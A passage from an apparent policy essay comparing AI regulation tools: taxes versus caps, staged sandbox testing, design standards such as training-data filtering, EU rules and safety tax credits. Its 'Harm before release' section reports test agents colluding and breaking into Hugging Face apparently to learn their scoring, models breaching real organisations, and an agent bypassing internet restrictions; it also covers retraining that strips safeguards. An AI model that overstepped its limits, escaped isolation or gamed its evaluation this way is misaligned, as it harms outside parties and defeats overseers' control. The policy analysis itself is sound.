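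A deposit also has less effect on an optimistic developer. Suppose the developer believes the chance of the accident is 1% and that testing would cut it to 0.5%. The prospect of losing $120 million then adds $600,000 to the value of testing. The deposit would have to reach $1.92 billion before this developer would spend the $10 million on testing.

### When a tax beats a cap

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the classic comparison of regulating by price and regulating by quantity. A regulator that knew every cost and benefit could reach the same result by ordering the right quantity or by setting the price that leads firms to choose it. Weitzman noticed that economists tended to prefer prices anyway, but he saw no general reason for it. He pointed out that companies almost never use prices to run their own departments. The choice matters only when the regulator is unsure of the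 costs or benefits, especially the cost of compliance.

Suppose a regulator wants a developer to reduce risk by 10 units. Each unit costs $1 million more than the one before, and the regulator expects the tenth to cost $10 million and to be worth $10 million to society. It can order the developer to remove 10 units, or it can charge $10 million for each unit of risk the developer fails to remove. But every unit may turn out to cost $2 million more or $2 million less than the regulator expected, with equal probability.

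If costs are higher than expected, the taxed developer stops at 8 units, where the next one would cost as much as the tax, and saves about $22 million by leaving out the last two. Whether society gains depends on how fast the value of another unit of safety rises as the amount of safety falls. If it rises by $3 million a unit, the two missing units were worth $26 million, and the tax leaves society $4 million worse off than the order would. If it rises by only $0.5 million a unit, they were worth $21 million, and the tax leaves society $1 million better off. If costs are lower than expected, the developer continues to 12 units, and the tax does better or worse than the order by the same amounts.

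Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a tax is

Δ = s²(B'' + C'') / (2C''²)

where s² is the variance of the marginal cost, C'' is the slope of marginal cost and B'' is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each further unit of safety is worth less than the last. In the example s² is 4 and C'' is 1. With B'' at −3, the formula gives −4, so the cap is better. With B'' at −0.5, it gives +1, so the tax is better. A tax protects firms from unexpectedly high costs, and a cap protects the public from unexpectedly high risk.

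The regulator's uncertainty about benefits does not appear in the formula, as Bourany (2023) notes in the lecture slides *Price vs Quantity*. Weitzman assumes that surprises about benefits are independent of surprises about costs, so on average surprises about benefits affect both instruments equally. That assumption may be wrong for AI, because a sudden jump in ability could make models both more dangerous and more expensive to safeguard. A fixed tax would then produce less safety just when safety was worth more, which favours a cap.

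A sudden catastrophe threshold seems to favour a cap even more strongly. If AI were fairly harmless up to some known amount of compute and disastrous beyond it, staying below that amount would be so valuable that no regulator should let total compute depend on how firms react to a price. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them is wasteful, because some could do it far more cheaply than others. But if the government only offers a price, so few planes may come that people die.

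The case is weaker when nobody knows where the threshold lies. Suppose a $100 billion disaster will strike once total compute passes some point, equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200 units. Each unit in that range adds a 1% chance of disaster, or $1 billion of expected harm. The marginal expected harm is constant, so B'' is zero and a tax is better under the formula. This treats a 1% chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion, which is hard to accept if the disaster could kill millions of people.

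Two later papers qualify the rule in ways that matter for AI. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can beat tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, even if the exchange rate reflects the expected difference in benefits. Compute used by a careful developer and compute used by a careless one may be imperfect substitutes, so Christoph's risk multipliers would not guarantee that trading was the better choice. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) finds that governments regulating separately should each compare the slopes of their own benefits and costs. When a danger crosses borders, each country receives only part of the world's benefits from reducing it, so a country's benefit curve may be flatter than the world's, and it may choose a tax where the world would do better with a cap.

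All these results assume that the regulator can measure a quantity tied to harm. Weitzman mentions open-pit mines, where a tax is at a disadvantage to an equipment rule because the pollution seeps into the ground and inspectors can hardly measure it. If compute is a poor guide to danger, a regulator can apply the formula correctly and still control the wrong thing.

### Why Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles prefer staged testing

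In Weitzman's model, the developer knows its costs better than the regulator does. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, instead assumes that developers and regulators disagree about how much harm a model will do, and that the regulator cannot see what a developer believes. It concludes that an ordinary tax cannot achieve the best outcome, but a two-stage rule can.

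Their model has one developer, a finished algorithm and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release the algorithm to all N people or test it on a smaller number of users, μ₁. Harm to the public rises in proportion to the number of users. A test produces information with probability (μ₁/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users at which a result is certain. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower α makes a small test more likely to produce information. In the second period, the developer can release the algorithm more widely or withdraw it.

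If the expected benefit of another user exceeds the expected harm to everyone, the best policy is to release at once. Otherwise the best size for the test is

μ₁ = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α))

up to a maximum of κ. Λ compares what society stands to gain per person from a later release with what it expects to lose per tester now, and gives the future whatever weight it deserves.

An example with invented figures shows how the taxes go wrong. A million people could use the algorithm. Each would get $10 of value from it in each period, and the developer charges them the full $10. The algorithm does either no harm or $40 of harm to the public per user. The regulator thinks the two are equally likely, so it expects $20 of harm per user. The developer puts the chance of harm at 10%, so it expects $4. The two periods count equally, α is one half, κ is 500,000, and a successful test reveals whether the algorithm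 is harmful.

In the regulator's view, each tester costs society $10 now, and each person gains $5 on average if release depends on a good result. Λ is therefore 0.5, and the best test has 125,000 users, which gives the regulator a 50% chance of learning the answer.

Suppose the government taxes harm after it happens. The developer expects to pay $4 per user and collect $10, so it releases to everybody immediately. If the government instead charges in advance for the harm it expects, $20 per user, the developer loses $10 on each tester. It still tests because it is 90% sure that the algorithm is harmless and that a test will lead to a profitable release. Its Λ is 0.9, and it tests on 405,000 people.

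| Policy | Users in period one | Result in period one | Result in period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1,000,000 | −$10 million | −$10 million | −$20 million |
| Tax on harm after it happens | 1,000,000 | −$10 million | +$5 million | −$5 million |
| Tax on expected harm | 405,000 | −$4.05 million | +$4.5 million | +$0.45 million |
| Best test, then release or withdrawal | 125,000 | −$1.25 million | +$2.5 million | +$1.25 million |

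These are the results the regulator expects. Both taxes do far better than no regulation. When Guerreiro and colleagues say taxes fail, they mean that taxes fall short of the best possible outcome.

If the regulator knew what the developer believed, it could correct the rate. A first-period tax of $28 per user would lead this optimist to test on exactly 125,000 people. But a developer that shared the regulator's view would need a rate of $20, and at $28 it would test on only about 39,000. Asking developers what they believe does not help, because the optimist would claim to share the regulator's view to save $8 per tester. The regulator therefore has to set a single rate, which will be wrong for most developers.

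The two-stage policy avoids the question:

1. The regulator either allows full release or sends the algorithm to a sandbox, a controlled trial with a maximum number of users.
2. After the trial, everyone sees the results, and the regulator either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm.

The regulator doesn't need to know what each developer thinks. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that every developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants to test on at least as many people as the limit allows, and therefore tests on exactly that many.

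Staged testing has precedents. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the approach. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, as a voluntary trial of this kind. Anthropic chose to start small, but nobody outside the company had the power to refuse the second stage.

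The argument against taxes applies only to a constant charge per user. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax that works perfectly. The developer owes nothing if it serves the right number of users, and all its revenue, sometimes more, if it serves any other number. This tax is a limit on users enforced by a fine, and the regulator needs all the information to set it that it would need for the two-stage policy.

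### From liability to approval

The original 2023 version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, came to a different conclusion. According to its abstract, neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough to produce the best outcome, but mandatory testing combined with liability for harm came close if testing was cheap, even when developers could not pay for all the damage they caused. By March 2025, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles had replaced this with the two-stage policy, which ties approval to the test results, and the May 2026 version keeps it.

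Limited liability still matters in the new version. Suppose the developer in the example agrees with the regulator that the chance of harm is 50%, but cannot pay more than it earns. If the algorithm is harmful, the developer hands over its $10 per user and the public bears the other $30. The developer expects to keep $5 per user, so it releases the algorithm. A tax on expected harm also fails. The tax is $20 per tester, but the government can collect only $10, so testing costs the developer nothing and it tests on too many people. The two-stage policy still works because it does not depend on the developer's ability to pay. A large enough deposit would solve the problem of a developer that cannot pay for the harm, but not of one that is too optimistic about the risk.

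Guerreiro and colleagues accept that a tax on actual damage works well if developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, the two sides mostly agree, and the government can make developers pay. They see American reliance on lawsuits as a bet that those conditions hold, and the European Union's bans and sandboxes as closer to their own policy.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

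The model assumes that harm during testing is proportional to the number of testers. In the example, a dangerous algorithm causes $5 million of damage with 125,000 testers and none with no testers. This assumption fits spam or bad advice, but not an AI system that thieves copy or that causes damage inside the company before release. It also badly underestimates the harm from a trial in which a single user learns to make a biological weapon, so limiting the number of users is the wrong way to control dangers like these.

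The trial also has to be reversible. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight. Testing then has no value, and the regulator should allow release only if the expected benefits already exceed the expected harm. Open-weight models come close to this case because anyone can download and keep them. But a developer could first offer such a model through its own servers, where the developer can still switch it off, and publish the weights after the regulator has seen the results.

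A more basic difficulty is that the model evaluates every policy using the regulator's beliefs. If the developer in the example is right that the chance of harm is only 10%, immediate release under a tax on actual harm would be worth $15 million to society, which is $9.75 million more than the two-stage policy's $5.25 million. If the regulator is right, the two-stage policy is worth $6.25 million more than the tax. Guerreiro and colleagues show how a regulator can achieve its goals without knowing what developers believe, but not that those goals are the right ones, and they acknowledge that dominant firms may capture the regulator.

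The model also leaves out safety work, because the developer starts with a finished algorithm and decides only how many people may use it. In practice, the prospect of a refusal would give developers a reason to build an algorithm that can pass. But a developer that expected to pass comfortably would gain nothing from making its algorithm safer still. Under the 2023 combination of testing and liability, that developer would still gain, because every further reduction in harm would lower the damages it expected to pay.

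## The case for preventing hazards by design standards

A regulator could also ask, before a product is finished, whether it needs its hazardous part at all. In *Principled Prevention*, Malloy, a law professor at UCLA, works out how a law on toxic chemicals could start with that question.

According to Malloy, American regulators usually allow the use of a hazardous chemical, decide how much exposure is acceptable, and require filters, ventilation or protective clothing to keep people's exposure below that level. Malloy calls this conventional risk management and argues for trying prevention first.

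In 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved methyl iodide, a fumigant for strawberry and tomato fields. The agency had found that farm workers and neighbours would otherwise breathe unacceptable amounts of it, so it required respirators and buffer zones. It did not consider whether farmers had a safer way to kill the same pests. When it regulated decorative chrome plating in the 1990s, it did compare alternative plating processes. Plating with trivalent chromium cut emissions of the more dangerous hexavalent form by over 99%. The EPA still based its standard on pollution controls, partly because the trivalent process did not suit every job.

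The conventional approach works if regulators can find a safe level of exposure and controls reliably keep people below it, but Malloy doubts both. He quotes a maxim from the safety engineer Trevor Kletz: "What you don't have, can't leak." Scientists have repeatedly found harm from lead and arsenic at levels regulators once thought safe, and a single risk assessment can take 10 to 20 years. Controls also break down, and workers misuse them.

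Malloy finds no systematic evidence that prevention is generally cheaper than control, and he notes that lead-free solder costs more than leaded solder. He therefore bases his case for prevention on protection and reliability.

### Comparing the alternatives

A regulator that wants safer alternatives needs a way to recognise them. Malloy calls the method alternatives analysis. It has four steps:

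1. Choose the criteria, such as effects on health, technical performance and cost.
2. List the possible alternatives, including changes to the process as well as substitutes.
3. Collect data on how each option performs on each criterion.
4. Rank the options and decide whether any is both safer and viable.

The last and hardest step is weighing different kinds of harm against each other. Solder made of tin, silver and copper keeps lead out of landfills but takes much more energy to produce than lead solder. Software can combine the scores for each harm, but somebody still has to decide how much a unit of lead matters compared with a unit of energy. The analysis also needs data on every alternative, so it can require more research than an ordinary risk assessment. In 1991 a federal appeals court faulted the EPA's attempt to ban asbestos products because the agency had barely examined whether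 the substitutes might kill more people.

For AI, the same method would compare pairs like these:

| Hazard | Control | Prevention | Possible cost of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model knows facts useful for biological weapons | Train it to refuse, and screen requests | Leave the material out of its training data | Less help for legitimate biologists |
| A general model can do far more than its user needs | Restrict and monitor its use | Supply a narrow system | Weaker performance and a separate system for each task |
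| An agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) attacks outside computers | Monitor its activity, including after release | Train and test it on machines with no outside connection | Less realistic training |

Tsoy's travel agencies need a chatbot to understand cancellation rules but have no need for it to understand virology. But a narrow system is not always safer, because a program that only designs viruses is also narrow. The analysis should focus on finding a system without the hazardous ability, whatever else it can do.

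### Malloy's three types of rule

Once the analysis finds a safer alternative, the law has to get firms to use it. Malloy groups the rules that can do this into three types. Direct design standards require the alternative or prohibit the hazardous option. Direct performance standards require firms to at least match the alternative's results, by any method. Indirect standards encourage the alternative without requiring it. These types include seven kinds of rule, and the last column of the table below applies each to AI.

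| Rule | Precedent | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| **Design:** ban the hazardous option when a viable safer one exists | The European Union's REACH law makes manufacturers phase in safer alternatives to some of the most hazardous chemicals | Developers must filter dangerous biology from training data if the filtered model performs well enough |
| **Design:** weigh risks against benefits, and count fewer benefits when a safer alternative exists | American pesticide law as written, though the EPA rarely applies it this way | The regulator rejects a general agent if a narrower one could do the job |
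| **Design:** make firms use the safer alternative to meet a limit unless it does not suit their operations | A similar American workplace rule ranks ventilation above respirators | Developers must isolate training unless they show that the task needs a connection |
| **Performance:** set the limit at the level the alternative achieves | California set a limit of zero for asbestos in rock used to surface roads | A model must resist tampering as well as a filtered model does |
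| **Indirect:** make firms study alternatives | Massachusetts has required this of large users of toxic chemicals since 1989 | Developers must study data filtering but may decide against it |
| **Indirect:** make firms disclose safer alternatives they reject | California's draft rules on consumer products contain a weaker version | Developers must publish their reasons for not filtering |
| **Indirect:** review safer products faster | The EPA gives priority to reduced-risk pesticides | Filtered models get a shorter review |

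Malloy scores all seven approaches on eight criteria: protection, reliability, cost, innovation, overall benefit to society, consumers' freedom, firms' freedom and demands on government. He describes the scores as subjective. The outright ban scores best on protection and reliability but badly on cost, freedom and demands on government. Indirect rules are cheap and easy to run, but a firm can study an alternative carefully and then ignore it. The performance standard lets firms find a cheaper method, but they may choose a control that later fails.

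He does not pick a best option, because the choice depends on which criteria matter most to the people choosing. If a developer can withdraw a faulty travel chatbot and compensate its customers, low cost may deserve the most weight. Reliability matters more for an open-weight model because the developer cannot withdraw it.

The greatest difficulty in applying design standards to AI may be the demands they place on government. Malloy points out that environmental agencies understand equipment at the end of a production process far better than the process itself. An AI regulator that required changes to training would need people who know how to train large models, and it would have to compete with the developers to hire them.

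### Driesen's limit on dirty inputs

*Toward Sustainable Technology* (Driesen 2009) applies a similar idea to climate change. Most pollution law, including most permit trading, limits emissions from chimneys and exhaust pipes, but Driesen would limit the fuel that produces them. Under his "Dirty Input Limit", the American government could, for example, add up the carbon in the fuel the country burned in a recent year and auction allowances for 90% of it to refiners and fuel importers. No regulator could track every driver's emissions, but a limit on most fossil fuels would involve only about 2,000 companies.

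Governments used input limits to remove lead from petrol and to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Experts had expected substitutes for those chemicals to be expensive or impossible to find, but some were cheaper than the originals. An input limit can also allow trading. Small American refiners traded lead credits during the lead phase-out, although the trading delayed the removal of lead somewhat.

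Driesen objects to emissions trading because it weakens the incentive to develop expensive inventions. When the two factories from the first section each have to cut 50 units, High pays about $300 for its last cut, so it would welcome an invention that does the job for $200. Once High can buy a permit for $150, it no longer wants that invention. Low has more reason to innovate than before, but only if the result costs less than $150 a unit. Driesen worries because important technologies, such as solar power, often start out expensive.

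A tighter cap would restore the incentive, but in this example the government would have to cut the cap from 100 units to 50 to bring the permit price back up to $300. Driesen doubts that legislators would cut it that far. He also concedes that neither trading nor traditional regulation has a strong record of producing new technology.

As an input to AI, compute is a poor match for lead in petrol, because every gram of lead can do harm, while the same chips can train a weather model or a system for attacking computer networks. Detailed text about dangerous pathogens is a closer match, even though some researchers need it. Much of that text is free online, so a regulator could not control it through a few sellers, and inspectors would have to examine the training data itself.

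Allowances for such material should not be tradable. One developer could buy everyone else's, train a model on all the material and publish the model for anyone to copy. Total use would stay within the limit, but the limit would no longer protect anybody.

### What happened when researchers filtered the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether leaving dangerous material out of training data works as a safeguard. They studied open-weight models because users can retrain them to remove safeguards. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns) and each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data, and the others on versions without biology text that could help someone make a weapon.

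The filter first searched every document for terms from a list. Nearly 92% of the documents in the main training phase contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier was then used to select which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1% as much compute as the training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the word list, about 8% of the total.

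O'Brien and his co-authors measured the models' knowledge with a multiple-choice test on biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version that did not show the models the choices together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

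The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts how a model processes harmful topics. The results amount to a small alternatives analysis:

| Safeguard | Ordinary questions | After retraining on related biology | When a document supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Model shows the knowledge | Model shows the knowledge | Model uses the document |
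| Circuit breaking | Hides most of the knowledge | Fails much sooner than filtering | Mostly stops the model from using the document |
| Filtering | Model lacks most of the knowledge | Still works after 10,000 training steps | Model uses the document |
| Both | Model shows little knowledge | Still works | Mostly stops the model from using the document |

Filtering withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. When the researchers both retrained the models and gave them relevant documents, every safeguard failed, including filtering and circuit breaking combined.

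A company that keeps its model on its own servers could turn one of these weaknesses into an advantage. O'Brien and his co-authors suggest that it could withhold dangerous biological knowledge from the model and give trusted researchers access to a separate database. The model could then help a vaccine laboratory without making the same knowledge available in every other conversation.

The models in the experiment were small and weak by commercial standards, and a multiple-choice test does not show whether a model could guide somebody through laboratory work. O'Brien and his co-authors also admit that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. They think good data would be harder to get than computing time, since the test's creators spent more than $200,000 on their questions and documents.

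Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and his co-authors suspect that a precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or obedience to harmful requests can develop without any such documents. If so, filtering out virology papers would do little to stop a model from deceiving its users.

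In 2026, Rathi and Radford extended the method in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to what the models knew about other subjects. They also found that filtering became more effective as models grew, which is encouraging, although their models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

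### Harm before release

Data filtering mainly defends against people who misuse a model, but in 2026 several models caused harm while their own developers were training or testing them.

The largest of these incidents took place from 11 to 13 July, when agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed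 the attack four days earlier.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work on its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

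A rule that takes effect at release would not have prevented any of this. A cap on the number of users does not limit a developer's own tests, and a deposit due before release would not yet cover a model still in training. The people harmed in July were not customers or trial volunteers.

Malloy's distinction suggests that an earlier rule should require developers to remove an agent's internet connection, which is prevention, rather than restrict it, a control that failed in September. Agents that need to practise using websites could work with stored copies, and a developer that wanted a live connection would have to show why copies were not enough.

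Isolation can still fail if someone sets it up badly, as the misconfigured tests at Anthropic show. An inspector or independent engineer would need to check the machines before a dangerous test begins, which is much easier than predicting what 1,200 agents will do.

### "State of the art" in European rules

The EU's AI Act already regulates part of the development process. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art". Developers who fail to do so can be fined, but the Act does not specify which methods qualify.

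The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to adopt a state-of-the-art framework for managing severe risks and to run evaluations that are at least state of the art. The chapter defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. The standard should therefore rise as methods improve, without new legislation.

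The code also directs developers to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But the main report on a model's risks and safeguards is due only around the time the model goes on the market. A regulator that relied on this report alone could learn about a dangerous training environment months too late.

The code also does not put prevention first in Malloy's sense. It lists filtered training data as one possible safeguard, alongside training a model to refuse requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs, and releasing it in stages. A developer can choose one of the others without first showing that filtering is impractical. The code's test is whether the safeguards are good enough, much as the EPA considered whether respirators and buffer zones were good enough for methyl iodide.

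A duty to follow the state of the art also works only if somebody knows what it is. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had said they filtered training data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how well the filtering worked. The reports that developers file under the code could give European regulators some of this information, but competitors and outside researchers would need a published version to learn from them.

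### Principles first, rules later

The main danger of design standards is that a government may write an immature technique into law. In 2023, for example, a government could have required reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Developers of open-weight models could have complied fully and still released models whose safeguards could be removed with a little retraining. A law that required the word list from *Deep Ignorance* could become obsolete just as quickly.

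Malloy expects the same problem with chemicals. Before a rule takes effect, firms compete to invent the alternative that the regulator will choose. Afterwards, they have little reason to improve on it until the regulator reviews its choice. A performance standard should avoid this by leaving the method open, but firms often copy the technique the regulator used to set the standard because they know the regulator accepts it.

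In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that governments begin mainly with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers apply them, while governments urgently built up their own expertise. As safety methods matured, more of the principles would become detailed rules. Detailed rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce.

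The proposal rests on seven assumptions:

- Risks from frontier AI change quickly, and experts understand them poorly.
- Many safety practices are new.
- Developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators lack expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
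- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and his co-authors accept that a government that rejects some of these assumptions might do better with more rules from the start. The fourth and fifth assumptions fit together awkwardly, because if developers have reason to spend too little on safety and regulators cannot tell when they do, a vague principle lets developers decide what counts as safe. Anthropic's rewritten pledge to pause shows how far a company can move a standard that it both writes and must meet. The proposal therefore depends on close oversight from the start, before governments have the expertise to provide it.

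Schuett and his co-authors recognise that some requirements could become rules sooner than others. Isolation during hacking tests looks ready now, because the harm has already happened and an inspector can check for an outside connection without measuring how dangerous the model is. Data filtering is less mature. Developers could start by publishing what they filter and how well it works, and governments could set a performance standard once researchers had tested the method on larger models. For narrow systems, regulators should probably only require companies to study the alternatives, because regulators cannot know which of a company's tasks need a general model.

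Each of these rules could also have an expiry date. The lock-in Malloy describes lasts until the regulator reconsiders its decision, and a rule that lapsed after two years would force the regulator to reconsider.

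## The case for paying developers to make AI safer

Isolation rules, bans and broad safety duties all need a legislature willing to impose them on AI companies. Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, doubts that the United States has one. In *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), he proposes rewarding companies for safety instead, through tax credits, government contracts, royalties and public honours. He calls this catalytic because he hopes modest rewards would set off a larger change in what AI companies compete over.

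Part of Arbel's argument is political. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats AI as an arms race and calls for fewer rules, and the industry opposes even mild ones. A tax credit doesn't slow anyone down, and a senator can vote for it without restricting an American company. He thinks that as the race with China intensifies, rewards will look better compared with mandates.

He also expects rewards to produce knowledge that later mandates will depend on. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let its competitors copy it, nine years before federal law required seat belts in new cars. AI has no comparable safety device for a law to require. If credits paid for better methods and tests now, Congress could require their use later, and courts could meanwhile treat it as the "reasonable care" that negligence law requires.

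Arbel is also concerned with what people do when no inspector is watching. He says that every American lab has an internal "safety faction", and that rewarding its work would strengthen it when managers divide up engineers and computing time. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up its own body to spread safety norms before regulators wrote them down. This example and Volvo's show that companies sometimes move ahead of the law, but they don't show that a government reward would make them do so. The nuclear industry was reacting to an accident, and Volvo was betting on customer demand.

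The political claim has had one early test. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, began asking Republicans in March 2025 to put a 25% credit for AI security research into that year's budget reconciliation bill. Congress passed the bill in July without the credit. Fewer companies may object to a credit than to a mandate, but a credit competes with other uses of public money.

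### A tax credit for safety research

Arbel developed the tax proposals with Mirit Eyal, a tax scholar who also publishes as Eyal-Cohen. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI labs spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capabilities for every dollar they spend on safety. A tax credit would make safety research cheaper without changing the return on other research. In a review of Eyal and Arbel's 2025 draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, the tax scholar Narotzki lists the spending that would qualify: alignment research, tests of resistance to attack, methods for interpreting how a model reaches its decisions, and staff training in secure design.

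The credit has to be large enough to cover what a developer would lose by testing. The developer in the first section would lose $6 million by doing $10 million of testing. A 25% credit would give it $2.5 million, so it would still lose $3.5 million and skip the work. It would need a 60% credit to break even. A smaller credit can only change the decisions of developers who would lose less by testing.

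Arbel replies that AI labs have plenty of money and that the problem is how they spend each additional dollar. OpenAI promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and, he says, gave it 1% to 2%. He thinks a credit could change a research director's spending decisions, as he believes it did at drug companies under the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. That law rewarded research on diseases too rare to be profitable, and regulators approved hundreds of drugs for such diseases in the following decades.

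However, the number of approvals is weak evidence for a credit. The Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, which may have mattered more to them than the tax saving. Some of the drugs would probably have arrived anyway as science improved. A fair test would compare how much research on rare diseases grew after 1983 with how much research on other diseases grew, but Arbel does not report one. Officials can also count the patients who have a disease, an advantage that a safety credit would lack.

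Eyal and Arbel's 2025 draft included penalties as well as rewards. According to Narotzki, it would add a tax surcharge for preventable risks, take back earlier credits from a developer whose system failed badly, and spend the proceeds on independent safety research. *Racing to Safety* keeps the repayment rule. If the developer above could lose its $2.5 million credit in an accident that still had a 5% chance of happening, the credit would be worth about $2.4 million to it. But if it had already collected $100 million in credits, halving the chance of an accident from 10% to 5% would save it an extra $5 million on average. Repayment therefore slightly weakens the incentive from a new credit but makes past credits work somewhat like the deposit discussed earlier. It also makes the package harder to present to Congress as a pure reward.

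### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) sets three conditions for its 25% credit. A developer must spend more on eligible research than it did the year before, publish the findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public policy on how it handles dangerous capabilities. The credit would expire after ten years. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, written for the same group, Haykel gives the example of an invented company that has $1 billion of income and spends $40 million on eligible research. Haykel calculates its credit as 25% of that spending, or $10 million.

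He then describes the $10 million as income that Matrix need not pay tax on. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, that exemption would cut Matrix's tax bill by $2.1 million, or about 5% of what it spent, whereas a credit would cut it by the full $10 million. A developer that makes a loss owes no income tax, so it would gain nothing that year from either. Haykel suggests that the government could pay such companies the credit in cash or let them sell it.

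The example also applies the 25% rate to everything Matrix spends, including what it would have spent without the credit. A developer that spent $100 million on safety research last year and had planned to spend $110 million this year might spend $120 million because of the credit.

| What the 25% applies to | Credit if the developer keeps to its plan | Credit if it spends $120 million | Public cost of each extra dollar of research |
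|---|---|---|---|
| All safety spending | $27.5 million | $30 million | $3.00 |
| The increase over last year | $2.5 million | $5 million | $0.50 |

Under the first rule, the government pays $30 million for $10 million of additional research. Requiring spending to rise does little to prevent this, because a developer that spends one dollar more than last year earns a credit on the whole amount.

The second rule costs one-sixth as much but also has a flaw. Because this year's spending becomes next year's baseline, the extra $10 million earns the developer $2.5 million in credit now but reduces next year's credit by the same amount, as long as its spending keeps growing. The developer gains only the use of the money for a year. Congress could restore the incentive by fixing the baseline at, say, average spending before the law passed, although a fixed baseline becomes less useful as the industry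 grows.

Relabelling is harder to prevent. If the same developer spends $2 billion on making its models more capable and describes 2% of that work as safety research, it adds $40 million to its claim and receives another $10 million under either rule, without changing any of the work. Much of the work can also be honestly described as either safety or capability research. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user did not want, and also makes it easier to sell. Test results cannot always distinguish the two, because scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability.

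Arbel says the most serious objection to research subsidies is that AI labs could divert the money to capabilities work. He answers that labs already have all the incentive they need to invest in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational, especially if it damaged their reputation. He adds that he and Eyal designed attestation and audit rules to deal with the problem.

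The audits may help, but the argument about incentives overlooks that a developer can relabel research it was already doing as safety work and keep the money, which is easier than diverting the subsidy. Heavy spending on capabilities makes this worse because it leaves more work to relabel. Reputation also offers little protection, because tax returns are confidential.

The publication rule is a better safeguard, since other researchers could read the findings and judge whether the work was related to safety. But they could not tell whether the developer would have done it without the credit. According to Narotzki, Eyal and Arbel accept that good measures of safety do not yet exist and that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge claims. They would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refine them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour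 capability research.

A narrow credit looks easier to defend than a broad one. Americans for Responsible Innovation would support eight areas of research, including data privacy and "human-AI collaboration", which covers a good deal of ordinary product design. A credit limited to outside testing would pay for less research, but the government would know what it was paying for, because an invoice from an independent organisation that tried to break a model's safeguards is much harder to confuse with product design.

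### Rewards through customers

Arbel also proposes a tax reduction for businesses and individuals that buy a certified AI service, for example 10% of the price of each token. If the service cost $10 per million tokens, a customer would in effect pay $9. For a developer with $1 billion of eligible sales a year, the reduction would be worth up to $100 million. The developer would have to spend $400 million on safety research to get as much from a 25% research credit.

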